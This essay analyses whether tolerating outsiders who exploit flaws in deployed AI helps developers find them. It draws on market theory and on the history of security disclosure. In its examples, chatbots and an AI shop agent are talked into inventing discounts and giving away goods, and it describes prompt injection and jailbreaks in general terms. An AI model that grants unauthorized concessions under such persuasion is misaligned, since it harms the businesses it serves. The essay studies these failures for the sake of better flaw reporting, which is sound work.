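# Tolerated exploitation as a way of discovering flaws in deployed AI

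## What tolerated exploitation is, and the other ways developers learn of flaws

Companies that release AI systems to the public learn of some faults from outsiders. One way this happens is tolerated exploitation, in which outsiders use a fault for their own benefit. The company or legal authorities could punish them or reverse the gain, but choose not to, partly because the exploitation reveals the fault.

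A small online shop in Britain ran into such a fault in February 2026. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reported that the first offer was 25%. The chatbot eventually offered 80% and produced a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of about £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner saw it, refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue. The only source for the story is one anonymous Reddit post, but it is easy to imagine the same thing happening at other shops. A customer who discovers such a flaw can tell the owner, post about it, or keep ordering at 80% off.

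### Kinds of flaw, and who pays for them

A flaw is any property of a deployed AI system that lets someone misuse it, or makes it fail, in a way its developer or users would want corrected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses the word about as broadly, including flaws that involve no malice and haven't hurt anyone yet. When the Allen Institute for AI invited hackers to test its language model OLMo, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (*To Err is AI*, 2024) found that nobody could show that a model violated its developer's intent until the developer had written that intent down. They also had to separate systematic failures from single bad outputs, because a probabilistic model will sometimes produce a bad answer that doesn't indicate a larger problem.

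Flaws differ in whom they harm. A security vulnerability gives an outsider access to data or controls that belong to someone else. In prompt injection, a form specific to AI, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's interest. The user bears the loss and may never find out how it happened.

When a safeguard fails, the user usually wanted it to fail. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and an input that gets the forbidden material anyway is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests. Any harm falls on third parties, such as the targets of a fraud the model helped to write, who have no dealings with the developer and cannot report the failure.

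Other flaws show up in ordinary use, without an attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had made up, harming themselves, their clients and the court. Courts can shift losses from such errors to the business that deployed the AI. Hinojosa recounts the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline refused the claim and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer damages. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes regulators and insurers also pushing the cost of chatbot errors onto businesses.

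The last case is an agent that customers can talk out of money or goods, so that the business takes the loss first. The best-documented early example is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment in which a version of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Employees talked the agent into giving them numerous discount codes and some free goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and the shop lost money. Anthropic had both built the model and hosted the shop. The British shopkeeper presumably had not built his model. A business in his position can change the chatbot's instructions or take it down, but it cannot retrain the underlying model, and the company that could retrain it has lost nothing.

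### Five routes to the developer

Developers can test their own systems, but Longpre and colleagues argue that they cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. The other four ways of learning about flaws all depend on outsiders.

An outsider can report a flaw privately, by email or through a form. A private channel is any route that informs the developer but not the public, whether or not anyone is paid. A bug bounty is a developer's standing offer to pay for such reports. The OLMo test, held over two days at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, was a short-lived bug bounty. Its 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The judges also learned from the reports that they had connected the model to its safety filter more permissively than they expected,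 which made jailbreaks easier.

A public post about a flaw reaches the developer and everyone else at the same time. Many jailbreaks come out this way on social media. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to reporting channels that even experienced researchers have trouble finding.

Developers can also notice exploitation in their own logs. This worked for the British shopkeeper mostly by luck. If the checkout had accepted the code, the order would have had no odd comment on it, and he might not have found out until he did his accounts. An exploiter has no reason to announce himself, so the developer learns nothing unless the exploitation leaves a trace and somebody reads it. Missing money is fairly easy to notice. A jailbreak in a private conversation is harder to spot because it can look like any other conversation, and the person who wrote it may try to make it look ordinary.

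### Degrees of tolerance

Exploitation means using a flaw for gain, access or amusement, rather than only demonstrating that it exists. The hackers at DEF CON were only demonstrating flaws, even though the organizers paid them. The owner did not tolerate the British customer's exploitation.

The mildest form of tolerance is to leave rules unenforced. A developer whose terms forbid jailbreaks can let people who attempt them keep their accounts. A developer can go further and promise not to sue. Rainforest QA's *White Hat / Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is typical. The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who report a problem, provided that they give it reasonable time for a fix and do not defraud the company or its users. Such a promise is called a safe harbor, a protection that can also be set by law.

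Letting the exploiter keep the gain is a much bigger step, and clear examples are scarce. In June 2026, a BMW dealership in Toronto honored a mistaken price that its chatbot had offered a customer for his used car, which cost the dealership an extra $5,000, according to *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026). But the customer had not tricked anyone, so there was no exploitation to tolerate.

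At the far end, a developer or an organizer invites exploitation and offers a prize. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began in 2007, lets winners keep the device they break into and adds cash. Anthropic took a looser approach with its office shop. Its second *Project Vend* post (2025) describes the employees' tricks as red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. When the employees grew bored, the company handed the agent over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found creative ways to get free goods from it. The shop comes closest of all these cases to tolerated exploitation in the full sense, because the people in charge, who risked very little, let it happen and wanted the information.

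Inviting people to find flaws does not ensure that the developer learns of them. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* recounts that in 2012 Google withdrew its sponsorship of Pwn2Own after learning that contestants could enter without first disclosing their methods to the affected companies, and started its own contest.

### Disclosure norms since the 1990s

Security researchers have argued for decades about whom to tell first about a flaw. Around 1989, specialists discussed new software bugs on a closed mailing list called Zardoz. Its members disagreed about posting full details, which would help defenders but also any attacker who got hold of the list. Others traded vulnerabilities in secret. In flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a reader recalls that Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, undercut that trade by making it very easy to publish. He describes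 the list as a response to CERT, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, which he thought handled disclosure badly. Publishing the details of a flaw to everyone at once became known as full disclosure. Opponents included the security expert Marcus Ranum, who told a conference in July 2000 that it was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", or novices who run attack tools that other people wrote, as ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reported.

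A compromise took shape that same year. In June, a hacker who signed as rain forest puppy, tired of vendors complaining that they had never had a chance to respond, announced his own policy on Bugtraq in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). Under the October version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), a vendor had five working days to reply to a report, and the finder could publish if no reply came. A vendor that stayed in touch could have whatever reasonable time the repair took. Finders were to get credit, but the policy "highly discouraged" payment. CERT/CC (2000), the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, adopted a firmer rule in October. It would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed, but without attack code. Its staff reasoned that finders with no responsible outlet often felt they had to go public to make a vendor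 act. This approach, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline, is called coordinated disclosure, a name Microsoft adopted in 2010. Attitudes to payment were changing too, and in 2009 three prominent researchers took up the slogan "No More Free Bugs".

Ninety days became the usual disclosure deadline, largely because of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in any company's software. Google (2015) defended the limit by arguing that skilled attackers often already know of a flaw by the time its researchers find it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cut the deadline to seven days for flaws that attackers were already using. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would also publicly name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the details.

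AI is leading some organizations to shorten the ninety-day disclosure deadline. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the team's deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI makes it more likely that a second party will independently find the same flaw (rediscovery). Writing for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible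 disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

These deadlines were developed for ordinary software. McGregor and colleagues call vulnerability reporting "an imperfect fit" for AI systems, and Longpre and colleagues judge that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for software.

### Four measures and four views

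A publication deadline puts pressure on the time to repair, which is how long the developer takes to fix a flaw after learning of it. It does nothing about the time to notice, which is how long a flaw is in use or known to outsiders before the developer learns of it. Whether any arrangement is worth having also depends on the harm done per day while the flaw is open, and on who suffers that harm. As a rough sum:

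total harm = (daily harm before notice × time to notice) + (daily harm after notice × time to repair)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw in a shop's chatbot costs £200 a day, and that the owner takes 30 days to notice it and five more to repair it. The loss is £7,000. Now suppose somebody posts the trick on the second day. The owner learns of it at once, but so do many other customers, and the daily loss rises to £2,000. If the repair still takes five days, the total loss is £10,400, so the post has made things worse. If public embarrassment gets the repair done in three days, the total is £6,400, slightly less than without the post. Much of the disagreement about exploitation and publicity is about numbers like these, which people rarely know.

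The sum also counts every pound equally, regardless of who loses it. A shop that loses £7,000 through a chatbot it chose to install can decide that the lesson was worth the money, but it cannot decide that for a stranger who loses money to a fraudster using a jailbreak.

There are four main views on what to do. One is to let exploiters keep their gains, because people search hardest when they stand to profit and a developer that is losing money has a strong reason to look for the flaw. Another is to publish failures, so that users can protect themselves and developers cannot put off repairs unnoticed. A third is to pay for private reports, which supporters think would encourage the same searching without the damage. The fourth is that good-faith testers mostly need protection from lawsuits and account bans, and that anyone who takes money or causes harm should face the usual consequences.

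## The case for letting exploiters keep their gains

The case for letting exploiters keep their gains rests largely on a comparison with informed traders in stock markets, whom economists have studied for about fifty years. These traders know something about a company that its share price does not yet reflect. They profit at other people's expense, but their buying and selling pushes the price toward the right level, where everyone else can see it. Similarly, a person who has found a flaw in an AI system knows something valuable that others do not, and if he uses it, the developer may learn of the flaw.

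### Why anyone looks

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz showed that prices cannot be perfectly accurate, because research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that anyone knew, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who simply looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research. But then prices would reflect no research, and doing some would be profitable. The market can settle only if prices stay a little wrong, by enough to repay the people who study them.

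In their model, the return on a share has two parts. A trader can observe one part by paying a cost, and nobody can observe the other. As more traders pay, the advantage of paying shrinks, because the price gives away more of what they know and fewer uninformed people are left to profit from. Traders stop buying information when the informed and the uninformed do equally well after the cost. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solved in full, the share of the purchasable information that the price leaves out is

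1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the share of the information that the price reflects, c is the cost of the information, a is how much traders dislike risk, and n is the size of the observable part of the return relative to the unobservable part. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, the price leaves out about 11% of the information. Doubling the cost raises that to about 22%.

Searching an AI system for flaws also takes time and skill. If a developer pays nothing for reports and takes back every gain it notices, people who would search for money have no reason to start, although hobbyists and academics may carry on. The theory does not require the reward to come from exploitation, though, since a bug bounty is also a reward. Supporters of tolerated exploitation therefore have to argue that the gains from exploitation are a better reward, and they have some good points. Exploiters receive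 the gain without having to apply for it, and it tends to be larger when the flaw is more costly. It also does not depend on the developer agreeing that the flaw is real, because a customer who has obtained goods at 80% off has already shown that it is.

By this reasoning, slow repairs might even help. Dutta and Madhavan (1993), in *Price Continuity Rules and Insider Trading*, studied exchange rules that limit how far a price can move from one trade to the next. Prices may end up more accurate despite these limits, because informed traders can exploit what they know for longer, and the extra profit can persuade more traders to pay for information. By the same logic, a developer that repaired flaws slowly would attract more people to look for them, though somebody would have to bear the losses in the meantime.

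### How a dealer learns by losing money

Stock exchanges have traditionally relied on dealers, who offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. A dealer cannot tell which customers know more than she does. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how she should set her prices and what she learns from the resulting trades.

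Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and 20% of customers know which. The other 80% buy or sell at random, for reasons such as needing cash. If the share is worth 100, there is a 60% chance that the next customer will buy, because all the informed customers and half of the others want to buy. If it is worth 0, the chance is 40%. A purchase should therefore raise the dealer's estimate of the chance that the share is worth 100 from 50% to 60%, which makes its expected value 60. She knows this in advance, so she asks 60 from the start. For the same reason, she offers 40 when a customer wants to sell.

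When an informed customer pays a dealer 60 for a share worth 100, the dealer loses 40. When an uninformed customer pays 60, the share is worth 50 on average, so the dealer gains 10. With two informed customers and eight uninformed ones, she loses 80 and gains 80, so she breaks even and the uninformed customers pay for the informed customers' profits.

In return for her losses, she also learns about the value. A second purchase in a row raises her estimate of the chance that the value is high to about 69%, and a third raises it to about 77%. She raises her prices each time. Random purchases sometimes mislead her, but the informed customers all trade in the same direction, and Glosten and Milgrom proved that her estimate and theirs converge as balanced trading continues.

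The speed depends heavily on the proportion of customers who are informed. The table extends the example to other proportions, and its last column gives the average number of trades before the dealer is at least 95% sure of the correct value.

| Informed customers | Dealer's opening prices (buying / selling) | Average number of trades |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 / 55 | 150 |
| 20% | 40 / 60 | 40 |
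| 40% | 30 / 70 | 10 |

Each doubling of the informed share doubles the gap between the opening prices, which ordinary customers pay for, and cuts the number of trades to about a quarter. Vives's textbook account, *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (2009), notes that a market with more informed traders starts with a wider gap but narrows it faster, so nobody can say in general which market has the wider gap over time. The most attractive version of the case for tolerance applies this reasoning to AI. A crowd of exploiters does more damage on the first day, but the developer learns so much faster that the episode may do less harm overall.

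If ordinary customers can refuse bad prices, too many informed traders can drive them away and close the market. Glosten and Milgrom give an example in which 30% of traders are informed and the dealer has no selling price at which she can break even. Once trading stops, she learns nothing more from it, so the market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way. A shopkeeper who takes an exploited chatbot offline is in much the same position. He stops his losses but gets no further evidence from customers about what was wrong with the chatbot.

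### Why a lone exploiter stays quiet

The informed customers in this example take their profit without worrying about what their trades reveal. Somebody who expects to come back tomorrow would be more careful. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, analyzed a single insider who knows a share's true value and chooses how much to trade, knowing that dealers will adjust the price in response. The dealers see only the total of his orders and everyone else's. With one round of trading, they set the price by the rule

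price = starting price + λ × (net purchases), where λ = ½ √(Σ₀ / σᵤ²)

Σ₀ is the variance of the share's value as the dealers see it before trading, so it measures their uncertainty. σᵤ² is the variance of ordinary customers' net orders. Suppose the value has a standard deviation of £10 and the ordinary orders have one of 1,000 shares. Then λ is £0.005, so each extra share bought raises the price by half a penny. An insider who knows that the share is worth £10 more than the starting price will buy 1,000 shares. His order raises the price by £5, and he makes £5,000 on average. If he bought more, the higher price would reduce his expected profit.

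Kyle found that exactly half of the dealers' original variance remains after this round, because the insider's best plan makes his own orders vary as much as the ordinary ones. Half of the variation the dealers see is therefore information and half is noise, so they can remove only half of their uncertainty. In the example, the variance falls from 100 to 50.

The result holds however busy the market is. If ordinary customers trade twice as much, the insider trades twice as much and doubles his profit, and the dealers learn no more than before. Kyle describes the ordinary trading as camouflage, and the huge number of innocent messages sent to a popular AI system hides an exploiter's messages in the same way. On this model, a larger user base lets an exploiter take more, while the developer learns nothing extra.

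When there are many rounds of trading, the insider spreads his orders out. His information enters the price at a steady rate, and the price fully reflects it by the end of the day, but he has kept it from the dealers for as long as it was useful to him. Someone who has found a flaw often has no deadline like the end of the trading day, and so has even less reason to hurry.

Insiders who compete reveal a secret much faster than a lone insider does. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several insiders who know the same secret. Each knows that a rival may use up the opportunity first, so they all trade aggressively and most of the secret comes out very fast. As the time between trading rounds shrinks toward zero, it comes out immediately. *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* (Holden and Subrahmanyam,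 1994) shows that even a lone insider hurries if he dislikes risk. An exploiter who worries that the next update will remove the flaw he is using might also hurry.

These models predict that tolerance will reveal a flaw quickly when many rivals know about it, and slowly when one patient person or a cooperative group does. Jailbreakers who hide a method so that it keeps working behave like Kyle's insider. This is a problem for supporters of tolerance, because if many people have found a flaw, one of them would probably have reported or posted about it anyway. A developer needs more help with a flaw that only one person has found, and permission to keep the gains gives that person a reason to say nothing.

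It may be better for an insider to sell what he knows than to trade on it. Cespa (2006), in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, compared an insider who trades on a secret with an analyst who sells it to traders over time. The analyst competes with her own earlier sales and cannot control the information as tightly, so the market becomes more informative than it would with the insider. She sells to traders rather than to the dealer, so the parallel with selling a flaw to its developer is loose. Still, this result from within market theory favors paying people for information over letting them exploit it.

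### Businesses that pay to learn

Leach and Madhavan (1993) showed in *Price Experimentation and Security Market Structure* that a dealer with no competitors may deliberately set prices that lose her money, rather than wait for informed customers to come to her. These prices draw out trades from which she learns more about the share's value, and she can earn the money back later. Competing dealers do not experiment in this way, because their rivals would learn the same information without taking the losses.

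In its office shop experiment, Anthropic was like the lone dealer, since it could use what it learned to improve its own model. A shopkeeper who rents a chatbot is more like one of the competing dealers. If he lets customers exploit it, much of the benefit goes to the company that built the model and to other shops that use it. Deliberate tolerance is therefore likely to come mainly from businesses that both bear the loss and can fix the model.

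Bookmakers have the same problem with customers who know more than they do. Many respond by cutting the maximum stake of anyone who wins too often, or by closing the account. Pinnacle, an online bookmaker, has long advertised the opposite policy. It accepts winners' bets and uses those bets to correct its odds, while making its money from a large volume of betting at thin margins. It also sets low maximum stakes when it first posts its odds, and raises these limits closer to the event, after early bets have exposed the worst mistakes. The low early limits restrict how much it can lose on each mistake.

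An AI shop could copy the bookmaker's ceiling by letting its chatbot negotiate freely but capping the total discount it can give away in a week. The shop would treat whatever customers extract as what it pays for the information. The rest of the bookmaker's method is harder to copy, because a bookmaker knows from each customer's betting record whose bets deserve attention, and it can change the odds within seconds of a worrying bet.

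### Insiders and bad news

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* that a company's managers and employees should be free to trade on private information. He reasoned that their trades would move the share price toward its proper level before the news came out, and that the profits would reward people inside large companies for valuable ideas that a salary could not easily pay for.

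The main reply is that an insider can profit from bad news as easily as from good news, by selling before it becomes public. If the law let him keep that profit, he would have a reason to delay the announcement until he had finished selling and, in the worst case, to cause the trouble himself.

Data breaches show why the critics worry about delay. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a study by Lin, Sapp, Ulmer and Parsa looked at 258 breaches that companies announced between 2011 and 2016. The researchers found a significant pattern of insiders selling shares shortly before the announcements. Insiders with no regular selling program avoided substantial losses this way. If they sold because of the breach, their companies learned nothing from the sales that someone inside did not already know. The argument for letting people profit from flaws is therefore much stronger for outsiders than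 for a developer's own staff, who can hide a flaw or leave it in place.

### Betting against a company with a flaw

An outsider can also profit from a flaw without using it on anybody. In the best-known case, a security company called MedSec studied pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, an American company, and took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specializes in short selling. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price and keep the difference. According to Lincoln Daily News (2016), Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee for the research and a percentage of any trading profits. Block said MedSec had approached him about three months earlier.

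The two firms released their report on August 25, 2016, and St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. University of Michigan researchers reviewed the report and concluded that it had not proved that the vulnerabilities existed (Pressman, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*, 2016). In September, St. Jude sued both firms, accusing them of spreading false information to profit from a fall in its shares (Fortune, *St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters*, 2016). Its chief executive said in a statement that the firms had tried to frighten patients and had bypassed the established channels for raising security concerns (The Washington Times, 2016).

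Regulators later confirmed much of the substance of the claims. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that a hacker could break into St. Jude's wireless network and secretly change the commands in an implanted device (Star Tribune, *FDA says St. Jude heart devices vulnerable to hacking*, 2017). A government advisory, CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability* (2017), credited MedSec with finding a flaw in the transmitter that patients keep at home, and said St. Jude had validated the finding and written a patch.

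Fixes for the pacemakers themselves took until August 2017, by which time Abbott owned the company. Morris (2017) reported a voluntary recall of 465,000 pacemakers, though doctors could update the software without removing the devices. The American Hospital Association (2017) said the update took about three minutes and that it knew of no patients harmed by the vulnerabilities. A second advisory, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), again credited MedSec and warned that the new software could in rare cases make a device malfunction or stop working.

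The strongest evidence for the short sellers' side comes from the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), which the agency sent to Abbott after inspecting a St. Jude site. In 2014, a private security assessment commissioned by St. Jude warned of several risks, including a universal unlock code built into the high-voltage devices. A year later, St. Jude still had not carried the findings accurately into its own risk ratings, and it rated as acceptable some risks that the assessors thought it had not controlled. The public report of August 2016, which hurt St. Jude's share price, led to a fix for the transmitter much sooner. The company began a pilot release on December 7 and a full release on January 9, about four and a half months after the report.

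This comparison has weaknesses. The letter does not show that the 2014 assessors found the flaw that St. Jude later patched, and nobody knows how the company would have treated a private report from MedSec. The pressure may also have made the repair less careful. The FDA criticized St. Jude for releasing the fix outside its normal procedures, without fully investigating the root cause or confirming that it had finished testing for side effects.

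Unlike someone who exploits a flaw directly, a short seller makes money only if the public finds out about it, so he has reason to publish. He also has reason to exaggerate, and to keep quiet until he has placed his bet. But he does not need to hack any patients, and his profit comes from other investors. The method works only for flaws serious enough to move the share price of a publicly traded company, and one more chatbot jailbreak probably would not do that.

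Some traders may profit from security failures without publishing anything. Mitts and Talley, in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, compared companies that announced a breach with similar companies that had not suffered one. Before the announcements, they found unusual trading in the breached companies' derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the share price. Piccotti and Wang (2019), in *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets*, found two patterns of heavier trading in put options, which gain value when a share price falls. The patterns started about three and nine months ahead.

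Unusual trading alone cannot show who the traders were. They could have been the hackers, employees, or outsiders who had noticed weak security. But if they knew about the breaches, their knowledge influenced a few option prices for months before the public heard about the breaches, which is what Kyle's model predicts when there are a small number of patient insiders. Customers whose data had leaked probably would not have thought to check the options market.

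Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, quotes Mitts and Talley's view that US securities law would probably permit several forms of this trading, although conspiring to steal a company's information is almost certainly a crime. Levine doubts that the trading pays very well, because a breach often does little damage to the share price.

### Who uncovers fraud

Corporate fraud offers a broader test of whether money brings hidden problems to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all the reported cases in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, who might be expected to catch fraud, were not the main source of discoveries. In an earlier draft, they credited employees with 19% of cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. Information about fraud was scattered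 among many people, few of whom had the job of looking for it, which fits the argument that developers need outsiders.

Most of these people also had little to gain by speaking up. According to Business Ethics (2010), the study found that employees who reported fraud generally seemed to lose by it. The exceptions were journalists, who could make their names with a large case, and employees who could bring a *qui tam* suit. In such a suit, a person with evidence that a company has cheated the US government can receive part of the money the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that this money influenced who detected fraud and did not lead to more frivolous suits.

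The finding supports the claim that rewards encourage discovery. But the employees in these suits were paid for reporting the fraud, not allowed to join in and keep the proceeds. As evidence about AI, the finding therefore supports bug bounties at least as much as tolerated exploitation.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

These economic models are about share markets, where several things happen automatically that do not happen automatically when someone exploits an AI system.

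The dealer sees every order and can adjust her price just from whether it was a purchase or a sale, without knowing who the customer was or why the share is worth more than she thought. A developer learns from an exploit only if somebody notices and understands it. The British shopkeeper caught the trick on his chatbot only by luck, and a jailbreak may leave no trace in the accounts.

The dealer's losses also shrink as she learns. In the example with 20% informed customers, the first informed buyer gains 40. By the time purchases outnumber sales by eight, the dealer is asking more than 97, and the next informed buyer gains less than 3. By contrast, someone who exploits an unnoticed flaw in an AI gains as much the hundredth time as the first, and the damage keeps growing until the developer steps in or the exploiter loses interest.

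A dealer also has nothing left to fix once she has the right price. When harm before notice is added to harm after notice, the market models therefore in effect set the time to repair at zero. An AI developer that has noticed a flaw still has to find the cause and change the system without breaking something else. During that time, tolerating exploitation does as much harm as before but reveals much less, because the developer already knows about the flaw. So even if the argument is accepted, it gives much stronger support for letting people keep what they took before the developer noticed than for letting them carry on afterward.

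The most serious difference is in who bears the losses. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the dealer loses money to informed customers and recovers it from ordinary ones through the gap between her buying and selling prices. Those customers can see the prices and decide not to trade. The victims of prompt injections and jailbreaks have no such choice, and the developer may bear none of their losses. In that case, the developer lacks the strong incentive that made the dealer learn quickly, so it has less reason to look for flaws. It may not even learn from the victims' losses.

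AI agents that handle their owners' money are most like the dealer, because the owner bears the loss, can see it in the accounts and can cap it in advance by limiting the agent's budget. The market argument is most convincing here, especially if the owner can also repair the agent and several rival exploiters are competing for the money.

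## The case for making failures public

Supporters of publicity want to make failures embarrassing, so that developers have a reason to repair even the flaws that cost them nothing.

The American security technologist Bruce Schneier gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He wrote that software flaws are largely an externality, meaning that they harm users much more than the company that sold the software. A smart vendor therefore treats a flaw mainly as a public relations problem, and users who want it fixed have to make that problem worse.

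Schneier based this argument on his account of the industry's history. Researchers first sent details to vendors privately, and vendors ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors called the flaws theoretical until somebody built an attack. Vendors started fixing flaws routinely only when researchers published the full details. Schneier thinks coordinated disclosure works only because vendors know that publication will follow.

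He also argued that users who don't know about a flaw cannot judge their own risk or choose a safer product, and that secrecy protects them less than it seems to, because attackers are good at finding flaws themselves. He accepted that publication also informs attackers who had not known about a flaw, but thought the benefits usually far outweigh this harm.

Marcus Ranum, the critic who had complained about armies of script kiddies, took the other side in the same 2007 debate. According to *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, a message smcalearney (2007) sent to the Bugtraq list, Ranum called disclosure a marketing ploy that had mainly encouraged a gray market in exploits, which are working attack programs. *"Faux" Disclosure*, a post on the blog Shostack + Friends, makes a narrower objection, arguing that it is the threat of disclosure that gets vendors to act. Schneier's essay largely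 agrees with that. The remaining dispute is over how often somebody has to carry out the threat to keep it believable.

### Whether publicity speeds up repairs

The main evidence that disclosure puts pressure on vendors comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The study combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to see how disclosure changed the time vendors took to release a patch. Disclosure made a patch about two and a half times as likely on any given day.

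If that daily chance is otherwise steady, an average wait of 50 days falls to 20. Publication then causes less total harm than a private report made on the same day only if it multiplies the daily harm by less than about two and a half. In the invented example of the shop's chatbot, posting the trick raised daily losses tenfold, so repairing the flaw that much sooner would not have offset the increase.

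Public and private reports are hard to compare fairly, because finders may keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors tend to fix those first. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016) addresses this problem in its reanalysis of data from 2001 to 2003 released by Arora and colleagues. In the raw data, vendors took longer to fix the public flaws. The blog post adjusts for severity and other differences with a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a patch will appear on a given day, and concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to fix.

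That conclusion seems to rest on a backwards reading of the model. In this Cox model, a positive coefficient means that the patch arrives sooner, and the average effect of private reporting was positive. The effect also changed from year to year. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that a private report was nearly three times as likely as a public one to get a patch on a given day in 2001, but about 30% less likely in 2003. The model also explains little of the variation. It therefore does not support the finding of Arora and colleagues, which is still the best evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, but is old and sensitive to how the comparison is made.

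### What users can do with the news

Making a failure public can help users even if the developer does nothing. Someone who learns that an AI assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection can stop giving it access to email, or switch to another product.

A public report can also reach businesses that a private one would miss. If a customer tells one shopkeeper about a trick that works on his chatbot, other shops that rent the same model learn nothing. A public post lets all of them cap discounts or take the chatbot down, though their customers can also learn from it where to try the trick.

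The people harmed by jailbreaks are usually not users of the system, so they can do little when they learn that a jailbreak exists. The case for publicizing such flaws therefore depends almost entirely on whether publicity gets the developer to act.

### What attackers already know

Publishing a flaw does little harm if everyone who would abuse it already knows about it. Attackers do not report what they know, so researchers have instead measured how often different people independently find the same flaw.

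*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draws on records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

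*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reached higher figures by counting serious flaws that two different parties had reported to the same software project. Overall, 12.7% of the 2,679 flaws it studied had been reported in this way.

| Source | Flaws examined | Share that a second party found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stock of exploits | 5.8% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in the Chrome browser | 10.8% |
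| Herr and colleagues | 472 in the Firefox browser | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in the Android phone system | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 3.5% |

Much of the gap comes from which flaws each team studied. The private group kept flaws it could turn into working attacks, while the other data contain whatever people chose to report to the developers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public searchers look for different flaws and use different techniques. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than a person does by studying the code.

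The teams also asked different questions. Ablon and Bogart looked for cases in which the public found a flaw that the private group already had. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw found by two independent finders, one of which could be Google's automated testing system. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) gave an earlier estimate of 15% to 20% a year because it wrongly counted some duplicates, including cases in which that system had reported the same flaw twice.

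Both studies probably miss many rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could observe second reports only until a patch came out, since few people report a flaw the developer has already fixed. They also left out less serious flaws, which may be easier to find. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, told them that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. A chatbot trick a customer can find in an hour of conversation is probably more like these easier flaws, and people already trade many jailbreaks on forums.

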